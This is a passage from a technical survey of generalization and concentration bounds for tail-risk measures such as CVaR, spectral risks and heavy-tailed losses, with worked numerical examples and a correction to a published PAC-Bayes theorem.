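average true mean loss ≤ average empirical mean loss + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

where both averages are over models drawn from ρ. Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the developer may choose ρ after looking at the sample. For n = 60,000, KL = 500 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.065.

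### A penalty that shrinks with the tail loss

Mhammedi and colleagues proposed the first bound of this kind for CVaR. Let Ĉ be the empirical CVaR of the averaged loss: take each case's average loss over models drawn from ρ, then compute the CVaR of those averages. For losses in [0, 1], their main theorem asserts that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

average true CVaR ≤ Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 2εĈ + 27K/(5αn)

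where

K = KL + ln(N/δ)

ε = √(ln(N/δ)/(2αn)) + ln(N/δ)/(3αn)

and N is log₂(n/α) rounded up. K is the complexity term: the KL penalty plus a small allowance for confidence. The ε term covers a step in the proof that replaces CVaR by an ordinary mean.

Ĉ multiplies K inside the square root, so the square root shrinks when training makes Ĉ small, as it usually does. If Ĉ is zero, only the last term remains, and it falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Apart from logarithms, the sample size appears only as αn, so the bound has the right dependence on α, unlike most uniform-convergence bounds for CVaR.

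### Turning CVaR into a mean

The proof starts from the dual form, in which CVaR is the highest mean loss under any reweighting with no weight above 1/α. For a fixed model with loss L and worst-case weights q, the auxiliary variable Y = qL has a mean equal to the model's CVaR. For the system with ten equally likely losses at α = 0.2, q is 5 on the losses of 0.6 and 1.0 and zero elsewhere. Y is then 3 or 5 with probability 0.1 each and zero otherwise, so its mean is 0.8.

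The values of Y on different cases are independent, so Bernstein's inequality applies to their sample mean. Y is at most 1/α and its mean is CVaR, so its mean square is at most CVaR/α, which puts CVaR inside the square root in the bound.

But Y is unobservable because q depends on the unknown distribution, so the proof has to compare the sample mean of Y with the empirical CVaR. The weights average exactly 1 over the population but not always over a sample. If 23 of 100 sampled cases fall in the worst fifth, the weights average 1.15, and the dual form of the empirical CVaR excludes them. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore relax the dual set to admit weights whose sample average is within ε of 1. The true weights belong to this relaxed set with high probability. By Lagrangian duality, the highest reweighted mean over the relaxed set is at most (1 + ε) times the empirical CVaR, so the same bound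 holds for the sample mean of Y.

The final step extends the result from one model to a posterior. For any function g of the model, the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

average of g under ρ ≤ KL + ln(average of exp(g) under ρ₀)

The proof takes g to be nη times the amount by which the sample mean of Y falls short of CVaR, minus a correction for variance, where η is a tuning parameter. Bernstein's inequality ensures that exp(g) has an expected value of at most 1 for each model. Since the prior does not depend on the sample, the average of exp(g) under the prior also has an expected value of at most 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. When it does not exceed 1/δ, the average of g under every posterior is at most KL + ln(1/δ). The best η depends on KL, which the developer learns only after training, so the proof takes a union bound over a grid of η values,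 which introduces N.

### An error and a repair

The theorem is false as printed in the June 2020 version, and Atbir and colleagues restate it in the same form. The proof uses the same weights q for every model, but each model has its own worst cases.

Let α = 0.1, and suppose one model has a loss of 1 on one tenth of cases, a second has a loss of 1 on a different tenth, and both have a loss of 0 elsewhere. Each has a CVaR of 1. Let the prior and the posterior both give each model probability 1/2, so the KL divergence between them is zero. The loss averaged over the two models is then 0.5 on a fifth of cases and 0 elsewhere, so its CVaR is 0.5. With a million cases and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the theorem is about 0.52, but the average of the models' true CVaRs is 1.

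The bound becomes correct if Ĉ gives way to A, the average over ρ of each model's own empirical CVaR. Take one model with true CVaR C, and let s be the sample average of its weights. If s is at most 1, raising some weights until they average 1 shows that the empirical CVaR is at least the sample mean of Y. If s is above 1, dividing the weights by s shows that the empirical CVaR is at least that mean divided by s. So whenever the empirical CVaR falls below C, the shortfall is at most the sampling error in the mean of either qL or q(C − L). Both variables have variance at most C/α, so the Donsker–Varadhan step works with each model keeping its own weights. The result is

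average true CVaR ≤ A + √(27AK/(5αn)) + 27K/(5αn)

with K = KL + ln(3N/δ), and it fails with probability at most δ. The constants are the same, and the ε term disappears. (The leading part of the printed ε was also only half of what Bennett's inequality, the source of that step, normally gives.)

Ĉ is never larger than A, and the two are equal when the models in the posterior fail on the same cases. The repair therefore makes little difference for a posterior concentrated on similar models, but it matters for an ensemble whose members make different mistakes.

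### When the bound is informative

In this example, n = 60,000, KL = 500 and the total failure probability is 0.05, so δ = 0.025 in the original statement. Every model in the posterior has an empirical CVaR of 0.1 on the same cases, so A and Ĉ are both 0.1. At α = 0.05, N is 21, K is 506.7 and αn is 3,000. As α approaches 1, where CVaR becomes the mean, N is 16, K is 506.5 and αn approaches 60,000.

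| Term | α = 0.05 | α near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical CVaR | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Square-root term | 0.302 | 0.068 |
| ε term | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Last term | 0.912 | 0.046 |
| Bound on true CVaR | 1.321 | 0.215 |

The repaired bound gives 1.31 at α = 0.05 and 0.21 when αn = 60,000. The first value is vacuous, since no loss can exceed 1. Most of it comes from the last term, which does not depend on the empirical CVaR, so even zero loss on the sample would only reduce the bound to 0.91. The developer would need 1.2 million cases to bring the bound down to about 0.21 at α = 0.05, because αn would again have to be 60,000.

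Mhammedi and colleagues compare their theorem with what McAllester's earlier technique would give for CVaR, which is A plus a term of the form

√((KL + ln(n/δ))/(αn))

They call McAllester's version weaker for two reasons. One is that its first term is A instead of the smaller Ĉ, but their own bound had that advantage only because of the error, and the repair removes it. The other, which still holds, is that its complexity term does not shrink as the empirical CVaR falls.

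This helps only if αn is large enough compared with K. The McAllester expression leaves out constants. Brown's inequality for continuous losses supplies them, which multiplies the quantity under the root by about 5. In the example, the older bound is then about 1.03 at α = 0.05, which is lower than the newer bound, though both are vacuous. Near α = 1 the older bound is about 0.31, and the newer bound is better. With an empirical CVaR of 0.1, the newer bound becomes better once αn is above about 13K, or 6,600 here. Its advantage grows as the model improves. If the empirical CVaR is 0.01 and αn is 60,000, the newer bound is 0.08 and the older one is 0.22.

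### Subgroups and a single drawn model

Most developers deploy one model, but a bound on the average over a posterior does not guarantee that any particular model is safe. Atbir and colleagues prove bounds that hold for a single model drawn from the posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. They say these are the first such bounds for risks other than the mean.

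PAC-Bayes bounds also apply to worst-case risks over groups of data. The developer divides the data into groups, such as the classes in a classification task, and gives each group a reference weight, such as its share of the data. The risk is the largest weighted average of the groups' mean losses under any reweighting that meets two limits. No group's new weight may exceed 1/α times its reference weight, and the new weights must stay within an f-divergence of β from the reference weights. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the weight ratios, and the KL divergence is one example. Atbir and colleagues call this risk a constrained f-entropic risk. Without the second limit, it is the CVaR of the groups' mean losses.

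For groups with m_A cases each, the true risk of the drawn model h exceeds its empirical risk by at most the square root of the average, over groups A with their reference weights, of

(ln⁺(ρ(h)/ρ₀(h)) + ln(2k√m_A/δ))/(2αm_A)

Here ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. If the reference weights match the groups' shares of the sample, the average of 1/m_A is k/n. The penalty then depends on the number of groups, not the size of the smallest. If all groups get equal weight, a small group can dominate the average. Atbir and colleagues found that equal weights gave looser bounds on imbalanced data, sometimes much looser.

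This guarantee applies to the mean loss of each group, so it can miss rare failures within a group. If one case in a thousand fails completely and the rest go perfectly, the group's mean loss is 0.001.

A second bound treats every case as its own group. One case can change the empirical CVaR by at most 1/(αn), and McDiarmid's inequality then gives an error term with 1/α outside the square root. But the bound limits the drawn model's expected empirical CVaR on a new sample of the same size, and the empirical CVaR is on average lower than the true CVaR. For a safety guarantee, a developer would have to add an allowance for this bias.

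Atbir and colleagues use their bounds as training objectives. Their algorithm splits the training data in half and uses the first half to learn a prior, a bell curve over the network's weights. It then trains on the second half. Each step draws a model from the current posterior, computes its risk on a batch of cases, adds the bound's penalty and moves the centre of the posterior to reduce the total. At the end, it returns a drawn model and the bound it minimized.

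They tested the algorithm on 19 public datasets with α between 0.01 and 0.9, using a small neural network and a simpler linear model. The prior was the best of 60 candidates by performance on the second half, so the bounds include an allowance of ln 60 for that choice. The formulas then give the smallest penalty each bound could have had, even if the posterior had stayed at the prior. On two of the most imbalanced datasets, these minimum penalties are:

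| Dataset and bound | α = 0.9 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, classes as groups | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Mammography, single cases | 0.03 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Oilspill, classes as groups | 0.18 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Oilspill, single cases | 0.12 | 1.1 | 10.6 |

Mammography has about 4,470 cases in the second half and Oilspill about 375, only about 15 of them in the rarer class. The numbers are consistent with the reported results on the four most imbalanced datasets, where the class-based bound was the smallest for α up to 0.3. The single-case bound was generally tighter than, or very close to, that of Mhammedi and colleagues. For that comparison, Atbir and colleagues estimated the older bound from one drawn model, because the exact value requires averaging over the posterior.

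The posterior probably stayed near the prior in these experiments. It was trained for 10 passes through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, so the weights could hardly move compared with the bell curves' standard deviation of 0.001. A rough calculation for Mammography gives a KL divergence below 1. Almost all of the learning therefore happened on the first half of the data, and the guarantee is close to what a developer would get by testing a finished model on the second half.

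The tightest bound was also a poor guide to which model to use. The bound was always tightest at α = 0.9, but in 68 of 76 comparisons the model's F-score was highest at a different α. The F-score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Training with the class-based bound gave the best F-score on all four of the most imbalanced datasets and on 9 of the other 15. The single-case bound was best on the remaining 6.

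### Information in place of a prior

The prior that minimizes the expected KL penalty is the average of the posteriors the algorithm would produce, taken over all possible samples. With this prior, the expected penalty equals the mutual information between the sample and the learned model, which measures how much one can learn about the training data from the model. A developer cannot compute this prior, but a related family of bounds uses mutual information directly.

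*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* applies this idea to CVaR. Imagine n pairs of cases, with a coin toss deciding which case in each pair goes into the training sample and which into a validation sample. Let I be the mutual information between the coin tosses and the learned model's predictions on all 2n cases, given the cases themselves. If the predictions reveal nothing about which cases were used for training, I is zero. The expected difference between the validation and training CVaR is at most

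min{1/α, 2/√α} · √(2I/n)

The paper uses α for one minus the tail fraction, but the formula here uses α for the tail fraction itself. For α below 1/4, the 2/√α version is smaller, and it has the same dependence on α and n as the best bounds for a fixed system. It follows from constraints on the dual weights, which average 1 and never exceed 1/α. The sum of their squares is therefore at most n/α, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the list of n losses by a Euclidean distance d changes the empirical CVaR by at most d/√(αn).

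To extend its bound to the true CVaR, the paper adds 1.25/(α√n) for the expected difference between the validation sample and the population. It derives this term from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, so the factor 1/α reappears. At α = 0.05 and n = 32,768, the term is 0.14. Wang and Gao's inequality for a fixed model would reduce the term's order to 1/√(αn). The whole result holds on average over samples and has no confidence parameter δ, so it does not certify the particular model a developer has trained.

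I is also hard to measure. The experiments with logistic regression on flight data added random noise of a known size to the eight fitted parameters so that an upper estimate of I could be computed. Training samples ranged from 512 to 32,768 cases, and the tail fraction was 80%, 50%, 20% or 5%. The estimated bound was above the measured gap in every setting. The bound rose as the tail fraction fell, so smaller fractions needed more cases to bring it below 1, but the measured gap did not rise consistently. Doubling the noise lowered the bound and increased the gap in many settings.

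The other experiment trained a vision transformer to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using training sets of about 4,000 to 81,000 photographs. The CVaR level was 0.2, which in the paper's convention means the worst 80% of cases, so the experiment barely tested the tail. The information estimates required 140 training runs for each of three sets of pairs at each sample size. The resulting figure was much larger than the measured gap at every size, and the paper calls it a proxy because such an estimate need not be an upper bound. Part of the excess may come from the estimator. Each information estimate used only 14 observations, and the method replaced negative estimates with zero, so random errors alone would produce a positive average even if the true information were zero.

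## What changes when the whole loss distribution is weighted by rank?

CVaR counts every case in the worst fraction α equally and ignores all the others. A developer may prefer to increase the weight gradually as losses get worse. Spectral risk measures do this by sorting the losses and averaging them with weights that depend only on rank, so they are also called rank-weighted risks or L-risks.

### Weights on quantiles

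Write q(u) for the u-quantile of the loss, so that at most 10% of cases exceed q(0.9). A spectral risk measure has the form

∫₀¹ w(u) q(u) du

where the weight function w is never negative, never decreases and averages 1. If w is 1 everywhere, the result is the mean. If w is 1/α for u above 1 − α and zero below, the result is CVaR.

In a sample of n losses, the i-th smallest gets the weight that w assigns to ranks between (i − 1)/n and i/n. With w(u) = 2u and the earlier example of ten equally likely losses, the weights are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. The five zeros contribute nothing, and the rest give

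0.11 × 0.1 + 0.13 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.17 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 1.0 = 0.346

This is also the expected value of the larger of two independent draws. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) lists it as one of the extremiles, which are expected values of the largest of r draws, and also lists a risk whose weights grow exponentially.

| Risk | w(u) | Largest weight | Value on the ten losses |
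|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Exponential | exp(u)/(e − 1) | 1.58 | 0.278 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 2u | 2 | 0.346 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 on the worst fifth, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0.800 |

Every spectral risk is a mixture of CVaRs. *Coherent risk from finite models* (Kania, 2026) gives the mixture weights for a sample of n losses. If a_k is the weight of the k-th worst loss, the average of the k worst losses has weight k(a_k − a_{k+1}) in the mixture, where a_{n+1} is zero. For the extremile of the ten losses, these mixture weights are 0.02k for k from 1 to 9 and 0.1 for k = 10. They add up to 1, and the mixture is again 0.346. Spectral risks are therefore coherent, as CVaR is, and a developer who has bounds on CVaR at every level can average them into a bound on any spectral risk.

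An equivalent description uses the distortion function g, where g(p) is the risk of a loss that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is the total weight on the worst fraction p of cases. For losses between 0 and 1,

risk = ∫₀¹ g(P(L > t)) dt

For the mean, g(p) = p; for the extremile, 2p − p²; for CVaR, p/α up to a maximum of 1.

### The distance between distributions

Because a weight depends on rank, changing one loss can change the weights of many others. If one of the five zeros in the sample becomes 0.9, the losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 each drop a rank and lose 0.02 of weight. The extremile rises to 0.479, a smaller increase than if the other weights had stayed the same. As with CVaR, the terms are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

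One way around this is to bound the error in the whole distribution, then bound how much that error can change the risk. Prashanth and Bhat use this approach to extend their CVaR bound to spectral risks. A spectral risk differs between two distributions by at most its largest weight times the Wasserstein distance between them. For losses between 0 and 1, this distance is at most the largest gap between the distribution functions. The two-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits that gap to √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.0043, so the error for the extremile, whose largest weight is 2, is at most 0.0086.

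For CVaR the largest weight is 1/α, so the error is of order 1/(α√n). At α = 0.01 this error is 0.43 for the same sample, while Brown's inequality for continuous losses gives 0.143.

Kania proves that if two distribution functions differ by at most e, the largest possible difference in risk is exactly g(e), which for CVaR is e/α, capped at 1. No inequality that uses only e can therefore give a tighter bound. The difference is that large when one system never has a loss and the other has a loss of 1 with probability e. But if e is 0.43%, 100,000 cases from the second system would contain about 430 failures, and the first system would have none, so the two are easy to tell apart in practice. The bound is loose here, again because the DKW band has constant width.

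### L-statistics

Statisticians call a weighted sum of sorted observations an L-statistic. The theory of L-statistics provides a second way to derive bounds, by analyzing the sampling error separately at each loss level t. If a loss exceeds t with probability p, the share of n sampled losses above t has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is small in the tail.

Mehta and colleagues use this to bound the error for a fixed model. They assume only that the weights are bounded and that the loss has a finite moment of some order above 2, so the losses may be unbounded and the weights may jump. The typical error is then at most of order 1/√n. For CVaR, however, the bound still has 1/α outside the square root, because the proof multiplies by the largest weight before it adds up the levels.

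For losses between 0 and 1, the extra factor of 1/√α comes from applying the largest weight at every level, and keeping each level's own weight removes it. The distortion function of CVaR has slope 1/α only for p below α, where the sampled share has an error of order √(α/n), so the error in CVaR is again of order 1/√(αn).

### Guarantees for every model in a class

Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020), in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, extended the L-statistics approach to models chosen from data. They assume that losses are bounded and Lipschitz in the model's output, and that the events "the loss is at most t", taken over all models and thresholds t, have a finite VC dimension. For linear models with d inputs and the logistic loss, this dimension is at most d + 2.

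The proof replaces each case's rank in the sample with its true rank in the population. A case's weight then doesn't depend on the other cases, so the usual tools for averages apply. The replacement shifts ranks by about 1/√n. If the weight function w is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, the weights shift by a similar amount and the final error is of order 1/√n.

CVaR's weight function jumps from 0 to 1/α, so a small shift in rank can move a case's weight from one value to the other. This can happen only to cases near the jump, which are again a share of about 1/√n, so the average change is still small. But a later step in the proof measures changes by their root mean square, which is of order n^(−1/4) when a share 1/√n of the weights changes by a fixed amount. Khim and colleagues therefore get a rate of n^(−1/4) at best for CVaR, at which halving the error takes 16 times as many cases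 instead of four.

This slower rate is a weakness of the proof. In their experiments with one-parameter logistic and linear models, the largest error over a grid of models shrank at a similar rate for CVaR at α = 0.1 and for the mean. They estimated the true risks of the logistic models from only 20,000 cases, fewer than the 22,100 in the largest sample, so the results for the largest samples provide little evidence. Lee and colleagues' bound for optimized certainty equivalents, from the same year, has the faster rate in n for CVaR.

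Leqi, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals*, took the distance route instead. They bound the gap between the sampled and true distribution functions for all models and thresholds at once, by

2√(ln(4N)/(2n)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here N is the average number of orderings needed to sort the n cases by loss under every model in the class. It is at most the number of models, and it can be much smaller than the number of loss patterns. For example, three cases have eight patterns of passes and failures, but four orderings are more than enough to sort them all. If losses are between 0 and 1, the error in the risk is at most the gap times the steepest slope of g.

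For 1,000 models, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of 0.017. For a finite class like this one, the union bound and the DKW inequality give a smaller gap of 0.0073. The bound on the error in CVaR at α = 0.01 is a hundred times the gap, so it is 1.7 with the formula and 0.73 with the DKW inequality. Brown's inequality with the union bound gave 0.24.

In exchange, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every risk with a limited slope. A developer can look at the data, compare models by their means, extremiles and CVaRs at several levels, and then decide which risk to report, without adding a correction to the bound for that choice.

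Leqi and colleagues illustrate this with five image classifiers, each about 69% accurate on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18 had the lowest mean loss, at 1.247, but GoogLeNet had the lowest mean plus half the variance, at 4.376 compared with 5.353 for ResNet-18. Their figures for CVaR at α = 0.05 are less informative because each equals the model's mean loss divided by 0.95, which is consistent with averaging over the worst 95% of photographs, not the worst 5%. The loss in this test also has no upper limit, so the bound would apply only if they capped it.

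### Learning with unbounded losses

*Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses* (Holland and Haress, 2021) analyses a training algorithm for losses that are convex in the parameters and have finite variance. The weights must be Lipschitz, which excludes CVaR. Gradients are a problem because the weight of a case depends on the loss distribution, which is unknown and changes with the parameters. The algorithm avoids gradients by nudging the parameters in a random direction, measuring the weighted loss of one new case there, and moving the opposite way in proportion to the result. Each step uses about √n other cases to estimate the loss distribution, so n cases allow only about √n steps.

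Reaching an expected excess risk of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ cases, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data. A comparable gradient-free method for the mean needs 1/ε⁶, and gradient methods for CVaR need 1/ε² if α is fixed. Holland and Haress chose the √n split for simplicity and expect other choices to improve the rate. To get a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ, they run the algorithm several times and pick the best result using a robust estimate on held-out data.

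A faster version fits a simple parametric curve to the losses and uses gradients. It misclassified fewer cases than ordinary training on every dataset tested, but the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Weights with no upper limit

Some weight functions, such as w(u) = γ(1 − u)^(γ−1) with γ between 0 and 1, grow without limit toward the worst cases. A bound that multiplies by the largest weight is then useless, but Kania's exact formula still works. For this family, g(p) = p^γ, and for losses between 0 and 1 the error is at most g evaluated at the DKW gap. This bound is of order n^(−γ/2), and it is 0.066 when γ = 1/2, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

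Kania also proves a lower bound of order g(1/n) = n^(−γ) but does not claim that it matches the upper bound. For a single fixed system, the level-by-level argument closes much of this gap. At a level that losses exceed with probability p, the expected error in p^γ is at most p^(γ−1) · √(p/n). For γ of at least 1/2, this bound is at most 1/√n, so the unbounded weights do not slow the rate. For smaller γ, the expected error is of order n^(−γ), the same as Kania's lower bound.

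Kania proves that a method can estimate the risk uniformly well over all distributions on a bounded range if and only if g(p) tends to zero as p does. This condition fails if a developer defines the risk as 90% of the mean loss plus 10% of the largest possible loss. A failure with a loss of 1 then adds at least 0.1 to the risk of an otherwise perfect system, however rare the failure is. No sample of a fixed size can rule out a sufficiently rare failure, so for any method and sample size, some distribution gives an error of more than 0.049 with a probability of at least 49%.

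A developer can limit the weights by first replacing the worst fraction ε of losses with their average. The largest weight is then g(ε)/ε, which is 10 for γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. But averaging lowers the measured risk by up to g(ε), which is 0.1 here, and the developer has to add that back for a safety guarantee.

### Risks that are not convex

If w is allowed to decrease, the resulting distortion risk is no longer spectral. The best-known examples come from cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge gambles. In the version for losses that Prashanth and Bhat reproduce, people treat a probability of 1% as about 4%, and one of 50% as about 45%. Near zero, this weighting function behaves like p^0.69, so its slope there is infinite. Leqi and colleagues' bound therefore does not cover it, and the distance route gives an error of order n^(−0.345).

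Khim and colleagues study a related measure, the human-aligned risk, with a smoother, quadratic weight function. With the settings they used for logistic regression, the weight is 2.4 for the smallest losses, 0.4 just above the middle and 1.9 for the largest. The human-aligned risk of the ten losses is 0.255. Because the weight function is Lipschitz, their n^(−1/2) rate applies.

Estimating such a risk is thus no harder than estimating a spectral one, but minimizing it can be harder. If all the weight goes to the smaller of two losses, θ² and (θ − 1)², the risk has separate minima at θ = 0 and θ = 1, although each loss has only one. With weights that never decrease, convex losses always give a convex risk. With a decreasing weight function, the risk also can no longer be written in its dual form, as the worst average over a set of reweightings, so the guarantee for subgroups no longer holds.

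For the general case, Leqi and colleagues use gradient descent with a little added noise. If the empirical risk is smooth, the average squared gradient shrinks as 1/√T over T steps. The algorithm therefore approaches a point where the risk is nearly flat, which may not be the minimum. Each step also requires sorting all the losses.

### Minimizing a spectral risk

For non-decreasing weights, the main computational problem is that small batches give the wrong ranks. A batch of one case has only one rank, so training on such batches minimizes the mean whatever w is. Larger batches still give CVaR estimates that are biased downward, because they are still small samples.

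Mehta and colleagues proposed an algorithm called LSVRG that sorts the full training set only occasionally. Between sorts, it keeps the weights fixed and updates the parameters using one case at a time, with a stored full gradient to reduce the noise. For a smoothed version of the objective, with smooth convex losses and a penalty on large parameters, the expected distance to the minimum halves in each round. The guarantee requires strong smoothing, so it does not extend to arbitrarily small errors on the original objective. The smallest error it covers is proportional to the average of (w − 1)², which is 1/3 for the extremile and 99 for CVaR at α = 0.01.

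CVaR was also the hardest case in practice. On four regression datasets, LSVRG converged quickly for the mean, the extremile and the exponential risk. For CVaR at α = 0.5, it was no faster than stochastic gradient descent, and in a simulated dataset the order of the losses was still changing after 64 rounds. On 20,000 wildlife photographs, compared with training on the mean, training on CVaR reduced the losses above the 95th percentile but generally did worse on the rest of the distribution. Training on the extremile or the exponential risk generally did better than training on the mean across the whole distribution.

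Later algorithms address the same bias. Prospect, from *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023), stores a table of every case's loss, so it can estimate ranks without recomputing all the losses at each step. *SOREL* (2024) gives another stochastic method with convergence guarantees, but leaves non-convex problems, which include training most neural networks, to future work. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*, instead solve a dual form of the problem with a Newton-type method.

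*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves that the subgradients computed from sorted sample losses converge to their population counterparts as the sample grows, without requiring the losses to be bounded or their gradients to change at a limited rate.

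## What happens when losses have no upper limit?

Most of the bounds so far assume a largest possible loss, but some losses have none. An insurance claim can always be larger than any before it, and the logarithmic loss used to train classifiers grows without limit as the probability given to the right answer approaches zero. In these cases, a tester has to make a different assumption about extreme losses.

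### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose a tester draws a million cases from a system and sees only small losses. A second system is identical except that it has a loss of 500 million with probability 10⁻⁸. A million cases from the second system have a 99% chance of containing no such loss, so the two samples usually look the same. But at α = 0.05, that event alone makes the second system's CVaR at least 10⁻⁸ × 500,000,000/0.05 = 100. If the loss were a thousand times larger, CVaR would be at least 100,000, and the sample would be no more likely to contain it.

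Agrawal and colleagues' impossibility result for CVaR relies on the fact that moving a tiny probability from small losses to an enormous one can raise CVaR to any level, even though the new distribution has almost no Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. Bahadur and Savage had proved a similar result for the mean in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956).

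Unbounded losses severely limit safety guarantees. Any rule that gives a 95% upper confidence bound on CVaR and is valid for every distribution must return infinity at least 95% of the time, on every system. If it gave a finite bound more than 5% of the time on some system, there would be a second system with almost the same samples and a CVaR above that bound, and the rule would be wrong too often on the second system.

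If losses are never negative, a tester can still get a lower bound on CVaR by replacing every loss above some cap B with B. Any lower bound on the CVaR of the capped losses also holds for the original losses. The tester can therefore prove that a system is dangerous without assuming anything about extreme losses, but needs such an assumption to prove that it is safe.

### Light tails

The mildest departure from bounded losses is a sub-Gaussian loss, which exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)), where σ sets the scale. With at least 95% probability, none of a million draws is more than 5.8σ above the mean. The loss therefore behaves almost like a bounded one whose range grows very slowly with the sample size. The tails of sub-exponential losses shrink more slowly, as exp(−t) instead of exp(−t²), up to scale.

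Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) studied both types in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*. They bound the probability that the empirical CVaR is too high, which is the less dangerous error. Their sub-Gaussian theorem also requires VaR to exceed the mean by more than σ√(2 ln(1/α)). No sub-Gaussian loss meets this condition, because such a loss exceeds its mean by that much with probability less than α, while a continuous loss exceeds its VaR with probability exactly α.

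Prashanth and Bhat avoid the condition by comparing whole distributions, and their bound covers errors in both directions. For sub-Gaussian losses, the number of cases needed for an error of ε grows as 1/(α²ε²). The constants depend on the distribution's parameters, and the factor of 1/α² comes from the same loose step as it does for bounded losses.

### Heavy tails and a limited moment

For heavier tails, Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that E[L^(1+λ)] is at most M for every model in the class, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this bounds the mean square of the loss, but smaller values of λ allow infinite variance. For example, if P(L > t) shrinks as t^(−1.6), E[L^1.5] is finite but the variance is not.

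This assumption limits CVaR before the tester has any data. Agrawal and colleagues show that CVaR is at most (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)), which is about 7.4 for M = 1, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. A bound above 7.4 is therefore vacuous here, just as a bound above 1 is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1.

For a class of pseudo-dimension d, Mulumudi and colleagues give an excess risk of order

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (d ln n/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

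for the model with the lowest empirical CVaR. A single rare event explains this rate. Let a system have a loss of (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. Its moment of order 1 + λ is exactly M, so the assumption allows it. A sample of n cases misses the event 37% of the time, and the system then looks perfect. But its CVaR is the size of the loss divided by nα, which is

(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))

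With n = 1,000,000, M = 1 and λ = 0.5, the rare loss is 10,000. At α = 0.05, the CVaR that the sample misses is 10,000/50,000 = 0.2. For losses between 0 and 1, the error is of order 1/√(αn), or about 0.004. The gap depends strongly on λ:

| Assumption (M = 1) | Size of the rare loss | Order of the error | Increase in cases to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at most 1 | – | 0.004 | 4 times |
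| λ = 1 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 4 times |
| λ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 8 times |
| λ = 0.25 | 63,000 | 1.3 | 32 times |

The factor 1/α is outside the power here, and a better proof cannot move it inside. The rate equals (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)) times (1/(nα))^(λ/(1+λ)). The second factor depends only on the effective tail sample size nα, as in the bounded case. The first factor is the largest CVaR that the assumption allows, and it grows as α shrinks, whereas for a bounded loss the largest possible CVaR is the same at every α.

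A perfect test record also supports a much weaker conclusion when losses have no upper limit. If losses are at most 1 and a million test cases all have zero loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.00006. Under the assumption with M = 1 and λ = 0.5, no valid method can give a bound below about 0.29 at the same confidence level. This is because a system that has a loss of 4,800 in three cases per million satisfies the assumption and has a CVaR of 0.29, yet has a 5% chance of showing no losses in a million tests.

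For a choice among N models, there is a matching lower bound with ln N in place of d ln n. Mulumudi and colleagues construct many rare kinds of case and give each model the large loss on half of them. The best model depends on which kinds are slightly more common, and a sample with only about ln N rare cases is too small to determine that. They also extend the upper bound to sequences in which distant observations are nearly independent. This extension replaces the sample size n with about n/ln n, which raises the error roughly 2.4 times for a million cases at λ = 0.5.

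Agrawal and colleagues give confidence intervals for a fixed system under the same kind of assumption. The upper end of each interval is the highest CVaR of any distribution that satisfies the moment limit and has a small enough Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sample. In the example, it is about 0.7 after a million zero losses. It exceeds 0.29 partly because the interval must remain valid even if the tester checks it after every case and stops at any time. These intervals are typically narrower than those from estimators that discard the largest losses.

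Every number in these examples depends on M. If M were 1,000 instead of 1, the errors at λ = 0.5 would be 100 times larger. For computer simulations, one can sometimes derive a limit on the moment from the model itself. In finance, historical data suggest which moments are finite. Agrawal and colleagues cite orders of 2 to 5 for stock returns and 1 to 2 for incomes. This gives only λ, so for M they suggest estimating the moment from the sample and multiplying it by a large safety factor. They acknowledge that justifying this takes further assumptions, which are just as hard to check.

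### The error in the threshold

The empirical CVaR also uses an estimated threshold. Mulumudi and colleagues isolate the resulting error by writing the total error in CVaR as the sampling error at the true threshold plus a remainder. The remainder depends on how quickly the exceedance probability changes near VaR. If moving the threshold by u changes this probability by about u^κ, then an error of e in the sampled probabilities shifts the threshold by about e^(1/κ) and leaves a remainder of order e^(1+1/κ)/α.

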